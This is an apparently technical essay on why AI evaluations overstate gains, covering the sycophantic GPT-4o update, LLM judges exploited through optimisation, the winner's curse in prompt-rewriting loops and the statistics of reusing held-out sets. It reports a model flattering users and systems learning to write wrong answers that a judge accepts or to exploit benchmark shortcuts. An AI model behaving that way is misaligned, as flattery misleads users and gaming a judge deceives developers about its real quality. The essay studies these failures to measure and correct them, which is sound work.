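Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations of mathematics, coding, chat and personality generally looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some of the expert testers who try each model by hand said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and was researching related problems, but no evaluation in the launch process measured it. OpenAI released the update because of the favourable evaluation and A/B test results, despite the testers' concerns, and later described this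 decision as "the wrong call".

The A/B test was not fully independent of training, even though it used new conversations with real people. OpenAI judged it by thumbs ratings, which were also the source of the new training signal, along with side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. If users tend to reward flattery on the spot, a model trained on their ratings will do well in a test that counts their ratings. A larger test would not have corrected this, because it would have measured the same preference more precisely.

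### What OpenAI established and what it surmised

OpenAI knows first-hand what it changed, which checks it ran, what the results were and when it withdrew the update. Its account of the cause is much less certain. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. On 2 May, it offered an "early assessment" that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have combined to cause the problem. It believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect.

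The direct test would be to train the same update without the feedback signal and compare the two models. Neither account reports such a test, so the ratings are a plausible cause, but their effect has not been measured.

Later research gives the explanation partial support. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) compared how often people preferred the more agreeable and the less agreeable of two responses in three data sets. The more agreeable response led by 10.6 percentage points in data from paid crowdworkers, 8.6 in votes by Chatbot Arena users, and 1.5 in a data set designed to capture diverse values. Much of this lead came from cases where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user was right.

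The average combines very different results. When users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the gap was 23.4 points in the Chatbot Arena votes and −2.3 in the diverse-values data. Of the three sources, Chatbot Arena is probably the closest to ChatGPT's thumbs ratings, because its voters are ordinary users judging answers to their own questions. A small average preference can also have a large effect under optimisation. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that training increases sycophancy when sycophantic responses are over-represented among the responses with the highest rewards. The average over all responses does not show whether this condition holds.

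Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching user profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points across 14 models. This makes it more plausible that memory contributed to the April update's behaviour, but they did not test that update.

OpenAI changed its launch process as well as the model. It promised to add sycophancy evaluations and to treat problems of personality, reliability and deception as grounds for blocking a release, based on testers' impressions even when A/B tests look good. It also planned an optional early testing phase for some releases, and said it would give long-term satisfaction more weight when collecting feedback. A sycophancy evaluation tests one kind of behaviour, and it would have measured what the overall scores missed. But evaluations like this only detect problems that somebody has thought to measure, so the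 testers' vague complaints were more useful than they seemed.

### Correcting a pass rate with human labels

Once human labels have supplied a judge's sensitivity $q_1$ and specificity $q_0$, a developer can solve the earlier formula for the pass rate $p$ to find the true accuracy $\theta$. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978:

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

With $q_1 = 0.9$ and $q_0 = 0.7$, a system that is always wrong passes 30% of the time, and one that is always right passes 90%. A pass rate of 80% is five sixths of the way from 30% to 90%, so the true accuracy is 83%.

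Now suppose optimisation has taught the system to write wrong answers that the judge accepts. Sensitivity stays at 0.9 but specificity falls to 0.4, so a system that is always wrong would pass 60% of the time. A pass rate of 0.80 now means a true accuracy of 0.67, because 0.80 is two thirds of the way from 0.60 to 0.90. The next table compares this system with a starting version that was equally accurate.

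| | Before optimisation | After optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Judge's specificity | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Raw pass rate | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Corrected with labels from the old outputs | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Corrected with labels from the new outputs | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The system has not improved, but the raw pass rate shows a gain of 10 points. Correcting the rate with outdated labels can make the error worse, and here it increases the false gain to 17 points, because the formula enlarges every difference to compensate for the judge's errors, on the assumption that the judge has not changed.

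Specificity falls in this way in experiments. If the judge in Zhou's self-play runs passed every correct answer, its specificity must have dropped from 0.35 to about 0.08. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) reports the same pattern for small models trained on school mathematics. The researchers fixed each judge's pass threshold before training so that it accepted 80% of correct answers. As training went on, the judges accepted more answers while accuracy on held-out problems stayed flat or fell.

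### How much the labels can recover

Fresh labels remove the bias from a badly exploited judge's estimates, but the judge then adds little information beyond the labels themselves. Lee, Zeng and colleagues, whose variance formula appeared earlier, show that a judge must be fairly accurate for its corrected estimate to be more precise than one based on the same number of human labels alone. If its sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 0.85.

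*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares the correction with prediction-powered inference, which uses the labels more directly. Prediction-powered inference takes the judge's pass rate on all outputs and subtracts the average amount by which the judge overstated quality on the labelled ones. In the worked case, the judge passes 80% and people pass 67%, so the method subtracts 13 points. A tuned version gives the judge less weight when it agrees less with people.

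Suppose people label 200 randomly chosen outputs and the judge scores an unlimited number. The formulas in the two papers then give these 95% margins of error for the worked case, in percentage points:

| Method | Judge before optimisation | Judge after optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±6.5 | ±6.5 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | ±8.3 | ±17.3 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±5.6 | ±6.9 |
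| Tuned prediction-powered inference | ±5.1 | ±6.1 |

After optimisation, even an unlimited number of judge scores improves on the 200 human labels by less than half a point at best, and the Rogan–Gladen correction makes the estimate much less precise. That correction does allow the labelled answers to contain a different mix of right and wrong from the answers under evaluation. Prediction-powered inference needs labels on a random sample of the outputs being evaluated, but a developer should be labelling such a sample anyway if the system has been optimised against the judge.

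### Checking an old calibration on new outputs

*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) proposes an audit that costs less than labelling every candidate from scratch. A developer first uses labelled outputs from one system to learn what true quality each judge score predicts. For every other system, people label about 50 to 200 outputs, and the developer tests whether the average difference between true and predicted quality is zero. If it is not, the developer collects more labels or stops reporting absolute scores for that system. The audit is necessary even when all systems answer the same prompts, because a new system can write in a style that the judge overrates.

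They tested this on 4,961 prompts with five systems. The calibration came from one system and passed the audit on three others, including a larger model and one with a different system prompt. It failed on the fifth, which they had instructed to be unhelpful, overestimating its quality by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, GPT-5 supplied the "true" scores, so the experiment measured whether a cheap judge agreed with an expensive one. Also, nobody had optimised the unhelpful system against the judge, and its faults were probably easier to detect than those that such optimisation would produce.

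An audit of this size can miss smaller shifts. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.2, 100 labels will reliably detect an average shift of about 0.06 or more. Many real improvements are smaller than that. The test also checks only the average, so overrated answers on one topic can cancel out underrated answers on another.

A few labels from the setting where a judge will be used can be more useful than many from elsewhere. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) studied judges calibrated in one subject area and then applied to another. Recalibrating with 16 labels from the new area did as well as the best method that borrowed from other areas, and did harm half as often.

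The labels also have to record the quality the developer cares about. If OpenAI had corrected a judge with thumbs ratings from the new GPT-4o's conversations, the labels would have come from the right outputs, but the corrected score would have included any preference for flattery in those ratings. Labellers who check whether the user's claim is true before rating the reply would give different ratings.

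## Prompt-rewriting loops: confirming a winner on fresh and replicated data

Labels on new outputs can reveal a judge's mistakes. A loop that rewrites prompts is also subject to the winner's curse, because every round keeps the version with the highest score. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, isolated this bias by using tasks whose answers a program can check. Their experiments have no learned judge, so judge error cannot explain a gain that disappears on new items.

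Their loop starts from a one-sentence instruction such as "Classify the question." In each generation, a language model receives the current instruction and four of its failures, and writes four new versions. The loop scores these on the selection set and keeps the best one if it scores higher than the current instruction (greedy acceptance). All 20 generations use the same selection set. The tasks were sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 kinds of request (Banking77) and grade-school mathematics (GSM8K). In the main experiments, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters carried out the tasks and rewrote their own instructions.

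### How much of the winner's lead is real

Suppose the true effects of the $K$ rewrites in one generation follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$, and measuring each effect adds an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation $e$. The measured effects then have standard deviation $\sqrt{s^2+e^2}$.

The highest of $K$ draws from a normal distribution is on average $\kappa_K$ standard deviations above the mean, where $\kappa_4 \approx 1.03$ and $\kappa_{16} \approx 1.77$. The winner therefore leads the average rewrite by

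$$\text{measured lead} = \kappa_K\sqrt{s^2+e^2}$$

As in the regressional form of Goodhart's law, the expected true lead is the measured lead multiplied by the share of the variance that is real, $s^2/(s^2+e^2)$. This gives

$$\text{real lead} = \frac{\kappa_K\, s^2}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2}}, \qquad \text{overstatement} = \frac{\kappa_K\, e^2}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2}}$$

If the true effects of four rewrites have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points and the measurement noise has a standard deviation of 6, the measured effects have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{40}$, or about 6.3 points. The winner should then measure about 6.5 points above the average rewrite. Only a tenth of the measured variance comes from true differences, so the winner's expected true lead over the average is about 0.65 points.

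Noise of 6 points is realistic for a small selection set. A set of 16 items has this much noise when two rewrites differ in correctness on about 12% of the items. Quadrupling the number of items halves the noise.

| Rewrites | Items | Noise (points) | Measured lead | Real lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 6 | 6.5 | 0.65 |
| 16 | 16 | 6 | 11.2 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 64 | 3 | 3.7 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 256 | 1.5 | 2.6 | 1.6 |

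Scoring 16 rewrites on 16 items takes 256 scores, as does scoring 4 rewrites on 64 items. The winning rewrite's real lead is about 1.1 points either way, but its measured lead is three times as large with 16 items as with 64. Testing fewer rewrites on more items can therefore make the reported gain much more accurate without improving the chosen prompt.

A rewrite that beats the other rewrites does not necessarily beat the incumbent. In Hu and Tang's recorded runs, the first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but only 4 to 39% of later rewrites improved on the incumbent. The average later rewrite lowered accuracy by between 0.2 and 13.5 points, depending on the model and task. If the average rewrite in the example lowers accuracy by 3 points, the winner will on average appear 3.5 points better than the incumbent but actually be 2.35 points worse.

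Looking only at accepted changes makes the bias larger. A single rewrite that is 6 points worse than the incumbent, measured with noise of 6 points, has a 16% chance of looking better. When it does, its measured gain averages 3.2 points, which overstates the true change by 9.2 points.

To test the formula, Hu and Tang scored every rewrite in some runs on 600 held-out items. They then picked each generation's winner on a small part of those items and measured its lead on the rest. Across nine settings, the formula's estimate of the share of the lead that was real differed from the observed share by 0.064 on average. The estimate was too high where a few rewrites were catastrophic, because true effects then no longer follow a normal distribution. When they picked the winner on 16 items, between 1% and 51% of its lead on those items was real.

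### What the loops reported and what they gained

For their main study, Hu and Tang fixed the hypotheses in advance and ran each of four settings eight times. They drew 600 new held-out items. They took the failures shown to the rewriting model from a separate pool, so the size of the selection set affected only the scoring. The table gives the results of greedy acceptance in percentage points. The gap is the final instruction's score on the selection set minus its held-out accuracy.

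| Setting | Held-out gain with 16 / 64 / 256 items | Gap with 16 / 64 / 256 items |
|---|---|---|
| TREC, 1.5B model | 13.7 / 18.5 / 24.2 | 17.3 / 8.0 / 1.4 |
| TREC, 7B model | 14.0 / 19.8 / 20.4 | 16.6 / 5.4 / 1.3 |
| Banking77, 1.5B model | −0.6 / 0.0 / −0.5 | 13.2 / 5.3 / 2.7 |
| GSM8K, 1.5B model | 1.5 / −1.1 / 3.1 | 19.6 / 12.2 / 4.9 |

The final score was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 items in the selection set, and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. On Banking77 with 16 items, the selection-set score rose by 12.5 points over the run while held-out accuracy fell slightly. A larger selection set led to better instructions on TREC but had no clear effect on GSM8K, where no version of the loop gained more than 3.1 points.

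Part of the gap can arise because the 16 items happen to be easier than average, so Hu and Tang subtracted the starting instruction's own gap. In the second half of the runs, the remaining inflation averaged 13.6 points with 16 items, 7.2 with 64 and 1.7 with 256.

The problem is worse when there is little left to improve. Hu and Tang gave a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, an instruction that already worked well. With 16 items, the loop reported average gains of 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, but held-out accuracy fell by 1.5 points on TREC and rose by only 0.2 on Banking77. With 256 items, it reported gains of 6.0 and 3.6 points, of which 4.6 and 2.0 remained on held-out data.

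They also tested GEPA, a widely used optimiser that keeps a pool of prompts and has a language model rewrite them after reading their failures. In a run with 16 validation items, starting from a prompt that GEPA had already optimised, the reported gain was 25.0 points on both tasks, but the real gains were 1.6 on TREC and 4.1 on Banking77. These figures describe the scores GEPA uses for selection, whereas its developers report their own results on separate test sets.

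Using more validation items made GEPA's reported gains more accurate but did not produce better prompts. In two runs on TREC that started from a one-line instruction and used the same number of evaluations, the held-out gain was 18.5 points with 16 validation items and 19.0 with 256. The reported gain was 26.5 points too high with 16 items and 1.9 points too low with 256. The 16-item run built a pool of 91 prompts and the 256-item run only 9, so a wider search made up for noisier scores, as in the worked example.

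### Acceptance rules over a single decision and a whole run

Greedy acceptance keeps any rewrite that scores higher than the current prompt. Hu and Tang tried three stricter rules. Select-then-confirm picks the best rewrite on half of the selection set and accepts it only if it also beats the current prompt on the other half. The second rule uses McNemar's test, a standard significance test for paired right-or-wrong results. The third is a Bayesian rule that estimates each rewrite's true effect using data from pilot runs, and accepts the rewrite only if both the estimate and the measured gain are positive.

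They compared the rules on single decisions with fresh items and over whole runs with a reused set. The figures below are for 16 items, and the whole-run differences are averaged over the four settings.

| Rule | Average effect of one decision (points) | Whole run compared with greedy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | −0.47 | – |
| Select-then-confirm | +0.06 | −1.6 |
| McNemar's test at the 5% level | +0.06 | −5.1 |
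| Bayesian rule | +0.28 | −2.1 |

Every stricter rule made better single decisions than greedy acceptance, but none produced better instructions over whole runs. Select-then-confirm scored 1.6 points lower than greedy acceptance, with a standard error of 1.2 on the difference, which is too imprecise to show that it is worse. But the results give no sign that the extra check improved the final instruction.

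Splitting a small set leaves fewer items for selection, so on average the loop chooses a worse rewrite before confirmation begins. In the worked example, selecting on 8 items instead of 16 raises the noise from 6 to 8.5 points and lowers the winner's expected real lead from 0.65 to 0.47.

Stricter acceptance rules also don't produce better rewrites. On single decisions, greedy acceptance kept 44% of rewrites and the Bayesian rule kept 8%, and nearly 60% of the rewrites each accepted were harmful. The Bayesian rule avoided losses mainly by changing the instruction less often. This helps when nearly every rewrite is bad, but on TREC the early rewrites brought large real gains. With the 7B model on TREC, select-then-confirm accepted 10 changes over eight runs, compared with 19 for greedy acceptance. Select-then-confirm ended 6.4 points lower on average and did worse in all eight pairs of runs.

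The loop used the same two halves throughout, so the confirming half was fresh only in the first generation. Later decisions depended on items that had already influenced earlier ones, a problem that also affects shared test sets such as leaderboards. With 16 items, select-then-confirm still left a final gap of 10 to 18 points.

Reusing a selection set may also give greedy acceptance some protection. An incumbent that won partly by luck keeps its lucky score, and a new rewrite has to beat that score on the same items. Hu and Tang call this lock-in. In a small TREC experiment, they removed the incumbent's advantage by drawing a fresh 64-item selection set for every generation. Over three runs, the loop accepted 33 changes instead of 16, and the final gain was 14.4 points instead of 21.3. The share of harmful changes rose from 25% to 39%, though that difference could be due to chance. The loops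 with fresh sets also had fewer valid rewrites to choose from in each generation. The experiment is too small to prove that lock-in helps, but it shows that using fresh items for every decision does not necessarily produce a better prompt.

### Correcting the report

Fresh items can still show how much a loop has gained. Hu and Tang scored the starting instruction and the current one on 64 items that the loop had never used for selection. This took 128 evaluations, a tenth of the 1,280 needed for a 20-generation search with 16 items. The loops' reported gains were 10.8 points too high on average, with a typical error (root mean square) of 15.5 points. The 64-item audit had no average bias and a typical error of 5.7 points. The average real gain in these runs was only 6.2 points, so an audit of this size can correct a greatly inflated report but cannot confirm a small improvement, which would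 take a few hundred items.

The audit doesn't change the prompt, because it takes place after the loop has made its choices. Shrinking the measured leads doesn't change the winner either, because multiplying every rewrite's lead in a generation by the same factor, such as 0.1, keeps the rewrites in the same order. The correction helps developers decide whether to deploy the new prompt, keep the old one or search further. To get a better prompt, they need better rewrites or more informative scores.

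Developers without spare items can at least calculate how large a gain luck would produce. Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, did this for 36 prompts that classify online comments as toxic or not, measuring each prompt's accuracy on the group of comments it handled worst. They repeatedly resampled the test comments, subtracted each prompt's observed gain to simulate prompts no better than the original, and recorded the highest gain in each resample. Luck alone would give the best of 36 prompts an average gain of 2.7 points. The best prompt had gained only 1.9 points, so its gain is no evidence of an improvement.

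### What to replicate

A repeated test can expose only errors that differ between the two tests.

| What is new in the confirmation | Error it can expose | Error that may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Luck in the selection set | Shortcuts common to the whole data set |
| Topics | Facts or habits that help only on the training topics | Mistakes the judge makes on every topic |
| Runs of the search | A conclusion drawn from one lucky run | Mistakes that every run makes |
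| Format of the task | Dependence on layout or file order | Mistakes in scoring |
| Model that follows the prompt | Wording that suits only one model | Mistakes in scoring |
| Source of scores | Mistakes of the original judge | Mistakes that both sources make |

### New items: clinical notes and agent software

In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tried to improve a judge that reads the transcript of a medical consultation and an AI-drafted note, and has to detect facts missing from the note. They had removed known facts from some notes, which gave them ground truth that did not depend on any judge. They measured how often the judge scored the incomplete note lower than the complete one, counting ties as half.

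GEPA used 45 consultations to rewrite the judge's prompt and another 20 to choose which rewrites to keep. The researchers set aside another 47 and used them only once for each judge, at the end. They split the data by consultation because all the notes from one consultation share a transcript. Splitting by note would have put nearly identical material in different sets.

The winning prompt for a judge that checks one fact at a time gained 5.2 points on the 20 consultations but lost 2.3 points on the 47 held-out consultations (95% interval −7.4 to +2.7). The original gain was equivalent to two and a half pairs of notes out of 48, and a significance test on the 20 consultations gave p = 0.23. The winning prompt for a judge that reads the whole note at once met an acceptance rule fixed in advance but gained only 0.4 points on the held-out consultations.

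An earlier search shows the risk of applying a hard limit to a small sample. The search allowed a false-alarm rate of at most 10%. The winning prompt met that limit, wrongly flagging 2 of 22 complete notes (9.1%), but its false-alarm rate on unseen notes was 21.9%.

A failed confirmation applies only to the settings tested. These searches ran every candidate prompt without step-by-step reasoning, so the judge could not carry out the earlier search's winning prompt, which told it to list the facts in the transcript and check them one by one. When Fox and colleagues let the judge reason before answering, the prompt's held-out score rose from 0.546 to 0.669, where 0.5 is chance.

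Selection scores can also be too optimistic when far more capable models run the search. In *HarnessOpt-Bench* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026), frontier models improved an agent's harness, meaning the prompts, tools and control code around its language model. They could see scores on a validation set but had no access to the test set. In 115 of the 162 runs with a validation score (71%), the final candidate's test score was lower than the best validation score seen during the search.

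If the two sets were equally hard and selection involved no luck, about half of the runs should score lower on the test set than on the validation set. However, the 162 runs share only four tasks, each with a fixed validation and test set. If one task's test set is harder, every run on that task will tend to fall short. Ursekar and colleagues therefore conclude only that the best visible score is optimistic, and do not attribute the shortfall to selection. Comparing the starting harness's scores on both sets would help separate the effect of selection from a difference in difficulty, much as Hu and Tang subtracted the starting instruction's gap.

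### New topics and new runs: a research agent

Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, used GEPA on an agent that searches documents and writes reports with citations. The reward was zero if the agent's answer was wrong. Otherwise it depended on whether the cited pages existed, were relevant and supported the claims, with language models judging the last two. The optimiser learnt from 24 tasks and selected prompts on 24 others, and the test set had 500 tasks. No source article contributed questions to more than one set.

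On the reward's scale from 0 to 1, the winning prompt gained 0.202 on the validation tasks and 0.079 on the test tasks. Nearly half of the prompt consisted of training questions with their answers, so Lumer and colleagues checked for memorisation by testing it on the 24 training questions. It gained only 0.090 there, about the same as on new topics, so including the answers had lengthened the prompt without increasing its reward.

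Luck in selection better explains the difference. Gains varied widely between tasks, and with only 24 validation tasks the standard error is about 0.065, so a shortfall of 0.123 is not surprising for the best of several candidates.

They also repeated the whole search with new random seeds, which change the course of the search.

| Run | Validation gain | Test gain | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
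| 1 | 0.202 | 0.079 | 0.123 |
| 2 | 0.290 | 0.130 | 0.160 |
| 3 | 0.147 | 0.112 | 0.034 |

All three runs produced a real gain in reward on new topics, which is much stronger evidence for the method than one run would be. The validation gain was a poor guide to the size of the gain on new topics. The third run had the smallest validation gain but did better on the test set than the first.

In a separate experiment with only two runs per version, having the judges score every answer three times during the search reduced the difference between runs from 0.037 to 0.018. It did not raise the gain on new topics, which was 0.059, compared with 0.075 when they scored each answer once.

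### New formats and new models

A shortcut learned on some of a benchmark's tasks may also work on new tasks from the same benchmark. *Bad Genius* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from OfficeQA, a set of questions about US Treasury documents. In these documents, 95% of the lines that state a unit, such as "in thousands of dollars", come directly before a table. An optimiser can teach an agent to look there for the unit, which will also help on held-out questions but may fail on documents with a different layout.

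The CHASE system has one model improve the agent's harness while another, the Challenger, looks for a format change that removes the improvement but keeps the questions and answers the same. After each round, CHASE uses 24 new questions to test whether the format change really reduces the gain. If it does, later versions of the harness must keep their gain under that format too. These 24 questions confirm only the format change, not the harness. A further 76 questions remain sealed until the search is over.

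In the first round, the improved harness had 8.2 percentage points higher accuracy on the search questions than the starting harness. When the Challenger changed only the format of the search results, the improved harness did 5.1 points worse than the starting one.

The clearest evidence comes from 208 synthetic accounting tasks in which Zhu and colleagues had planted shortcuts. A rival optimiser that checks its edits on held-out tasks gained 11.7 points on the original tasks but only 3.0 after the researchers removed the shortcuts. CHASE gained 5.3 points on the original tasks and 23.1 after the removal. Changing the format of 21 software tasks cut the rival's gain from 8.6 to 3.8 points and CHASE's from 11.4 to 10.5. But the rival's gain shrank by only five successes in 105 attempts, so the software result is weak evidence by itself.

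Reserving a new confirmation set for every round uses up data quickly. Three rounds used 72 of the 246 OfficeQA questions, and each set of 24 could detect only large effects. The theory behind CHASE includes a safety margin for sampling error. For three sets of this size, that margin would exceed 100 percentage points at any confidence level. Zhu and colleagues used a fixed threshold instead, so their guarantee does not cover the experiment as they ran it.

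A prompt's gains can also depend on the model that follows it. Marchenko and Somov took four prompts found in a search using Gemma 3 12B, each of which had brought a statistically significant gain on the group that model originally handled worst. None of the four gains held up on GPT-4o-mini or Qwen3-235B, and two of the prompts made at least one of these models significantly worse. Luck in selection would make a gain shrink towards zero on replication but would not turn it into a significant loss, so the prompts had probably adapted to Gemma. A developer who will only deploy that model can accept this, but one who expects to upgrade has to repeat the confirmation on the new model.

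### Two confirmations under one judge

When a learned judge supplies the scores, the winner's lead can contain judge error as well as noise. Suppose the judge overrates some rewrites and underrates others, with a standard deviation $b$ that is unrelated to quality. The winner's real lead becomes

$$\frac{\kappa_K\, s^2}{\sqrt{s^2+b^2+e^2}}$$

Adding items reduces $e$ but not $b$. With four rewrites, $s = 2$, $b = 2$ and unlimited items, the winner leads by 2.9 measured points, but only half of that lead is real. Confirmation sets scored by the same judge would reproduce the full 2.9 points, however many were used.

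The help-desk example shows that a second successful confirmation is strong evidence against luck but hardly any evidence against judge error. Customers find the longer answers no better, but the judge overrates them by one point. The company tests the candidate on 50 new prompts, where the standard error is 0.28, and accepts it if the lower confidence bound on the gain is above zero. If the original gain had been pure luck, the candidate would pass one such test 5% of the time and two independent tests 0.25% of the time. With the judge's one-point error, it passes one test 97% of the time and both tests 94% of the time.

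A related problem occurs in research on decision rules chosen from data. Some researchers fit one model to choose a rule, then train another on held-out data to estimate how well the rule works. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) found this approach in 8% of the studies it surveyed. It shows that the approach can produce false gains even when the data come from a randomised trial. The second model is trained on new data, but its estimates are used in place of real outcomes and can be wrong in the same way as the first model's.

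Lumer and colleagues used OpenAI models as the agent, the optimiser and the judges. In one check, they had Claude Opus 4.8, from a different company, rescore the starting prompt and the winner on 12 held-out tasks. Its scores showed a gain of 0.129, compared with 0.069 from the original judges on the same tasks. If the gains varied between tasks as much as they did in the full test, the margin of error with 12 tasks is about ±0.2, so this check could not distinguish gains of this size from no gain.

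One of the researchers also labelled 48 citations without seeing the judges' verdicts. The original judge agreed with these labels 80% of the time on whether a source supported the claim, and it was too lenient in seven of the nine disagreements. It tended to accept sources that were on the right topic but did not support the specific claim. An agent could exploit that leniency on all 500 test tasks.

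## From leaderboards to judge prompts: using one held-out set many times

Fresh confirmation items run out quickly, because a loop that tests a hundred candidates would need a hundred fresh sets. Most developers therefore keep one held-out set and test every candidate on it. Each result leaks a little information about that set into the search, even if nobody sees the items.

### How a held-out set leaks

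*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that uses only the scores a leaderboard returns. Suppose the leaderboard scores answer sheets on 1,000 hidden yes/no questions. A participant who knows none of the answers submits 1,000 random sheets, discards those that score 50% or less, and answers each question by a majority vote of the rest. The remaining sheets are right, by chance, on about 51.3% of the questions on average. Their majority vote combines nearly 500 of these slight advantages and is right on about 71%, but the participant would still be guessing on new questions.

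The participant learnt only whether each submission scored above 50%. A prompt-rewriting loop gets about as much information each time it accepts or rejects a candidate, and it builds later candidates on the accepted ones.

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) traces false acceptances to three causes: choosing the best of several candidates in one round, testing over many rounds, and writing new candidates in response to earlier results on the same items. The usual remedy for multiple tests is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error by the number of tests. It covers the first two causes but not the third, because it assumes that the items did not influence the candidates they test. It is less clear how much harm this reuse does in practice. Sun and colleagues note that studies of heavily reused benchmarks often found less overfitting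 than the worst-case theory predicts.

### Thresholdout and the Ladder

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, proposed an algorithm called Thresholdout that stands between the search and the held-out set. For each candidate, it does the following:

1. Compute the candidate's score on the training set and on the held-out set.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, report the training score.
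3. If they differ by more, report the held-out score with some random noise, and deduct one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget is used up, stop answering.

The algorithm also adds noise to the threshold, so that repeated queries cannot reveal the held-out score by locating exactly where the answers change. With a threshold of 4 points, if a candidate scores 72% in training and 71% on the held-out set, the algorithm returns 72%. If the scores are 80% and 71%, it returns a number near 71%. When the two scores agree, the algorithm therefore returns a number that the search could have computed from the training set. This allows a search to query the held-out set a very large number of times, provided that only a few queries reveal overfitting.

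Blum and Hardt's Ladder, a method designed for leaderboards, reports the best score so far and updates it only when a new submission beats it by more than a fixed step. It rounds the new score to a multiple of the step. With a step of 1 point and a current best of 85%, it still reports 85% after a submission that scores 85.7%, but reports 87% after one that scores 87.4%.

A score between 0 and 100% can rise by a 1-point step at most 100 times, however many submissions there are. In the attack with random sheets, only a handful of the 1,000 submissions would change the reported score. Blum and Hardt prove that, with a suitable step, the reported score stays close to the true accuracy of the best submission so far. After $k$ submissions on $n$ items, the error is at most of the order of $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$, so extra submissions increase this bound only slightly.

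### Releasing only the decision

A loop that replaces an incumbent needs no scores, only a report of whether the candidate won. In *TAME*, Hamm and Zhang (2026) calculate how far the scores on a reused set can be wrong if the search receives only these reports. Their paper is mainly about protecting separate categories of a task, but the calculation applies more widely.

Suppose somebody fixes the random choices of the model that writes the candidates. The only thing that can then change the course of the search is which decisions were acceptances. Each possible history of decisions leads to a particular series of candidates, and none of these series depends on the held-out items in any other way. The researcher can therefore treat reuse as a problem of multiple tests and allow for every candidate in every possible history. With $T$ decisions and at most $k$ acceptances, there are at most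 $(T+1)^k$ histories. With probability $1-\delta$, every measured category score is then within

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{k\ln(T+1) + \ln(2CmT/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of its true value, where $C$ is the number of categories, $n$ the number of items in each and $m$ the number of versions scored per decision.

Suppose a developer has six categories with 1,000 items each and makes 100 decisions, with at most five acceptances, two versions per decision and a 5% chance of failure. The two terms in the numerator are 23.1 and 10.8, so the error is 0.130, or 13 percentage points. A single decision on fresh items would have an error of 0.056. Using fresh items for all 100 decisions would give an error of 0.073, but would require 600,000 items instead of 6,000.

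The same argument shows what other kinds of feedback would cost. In the next table, only the number of possible histories changes.

| What the search learns from each decision | Possible histories | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0.073 |
| Accept or reject, at most five acceptances | about $10^{10}$ | 0.130 |
| Accept or reject, no limit on acceptances | about $10^{30}$ | 0.200 |
| One score to three decimal places | about $10^{300}$ | 0.592 |

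An error of 0.592 on a scale from 0 to 1 makes the guarantee useless. The bound also fails if scores reach the search by another route, such as a log file that the rewriting model can read.

Hamm and Zhang give a separate formula for the gain in the average over all six categories. In this example, the measured gain is within 0.103 (10.3 points) of the true one, so only a larger measured gain is certain to be real. The loops that Hu and Tang studied gained 6.2 points on average over a whole run. The bound holds for the worst possible search, and Hamm and Zhang call it loose. A developer who needs to detect small gains must collect many more items or accept a weaker guarantee.

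### REUSE

Sun and colleagues count histories in the same way in their method, REUSE, but apply an exact test to each candidate. They count the items on which only the candidate succeeds and those on which only the incumbent does, and ask how likely such a lead would be if the two were equally good. In round $t$, after $p$ acceptances, with $K$ candidates per round, the permitted error for each candidate is

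$$\delta_{t,p} = \frac{\alpha}{t(t+1)\,(p+1)(p+2)\,\binom{t-1}{p}K^{p+1}}$$

The binomial coefficient and the powers of $K$ count the possible histories and candidates, and the other factors spread the total error $\alpha$ over rounds and acceptances. If $\alpha$ is 5% and each round has eight candidates, the permitted error falls from 0.0016 in the first round to about $10^{-14}$ by round 50, after three acceptances. If two versions differ on 10% of 2,000 items, the smallest gain that REUSE can reliably detect rises from about 2.7 to 5.7 points.

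They tested REUSE on a loop in which a language model edited a conventional machine-learning program that classifies forest cover. Each run had 200 rounds with up to eight edits per round. The researchers measured the true gain on 50,000 separate examples. These are the results over 30 runs with a reused set of 2,000 examples:

| Rule | Acceptances per run | False acceptances, all runs | True gain (points) |
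|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the best if it scores higher | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 |
| Paired test at 5% for each candidate | 6.4 | 4 | 6.45 |
| Bonferroni correction | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 |

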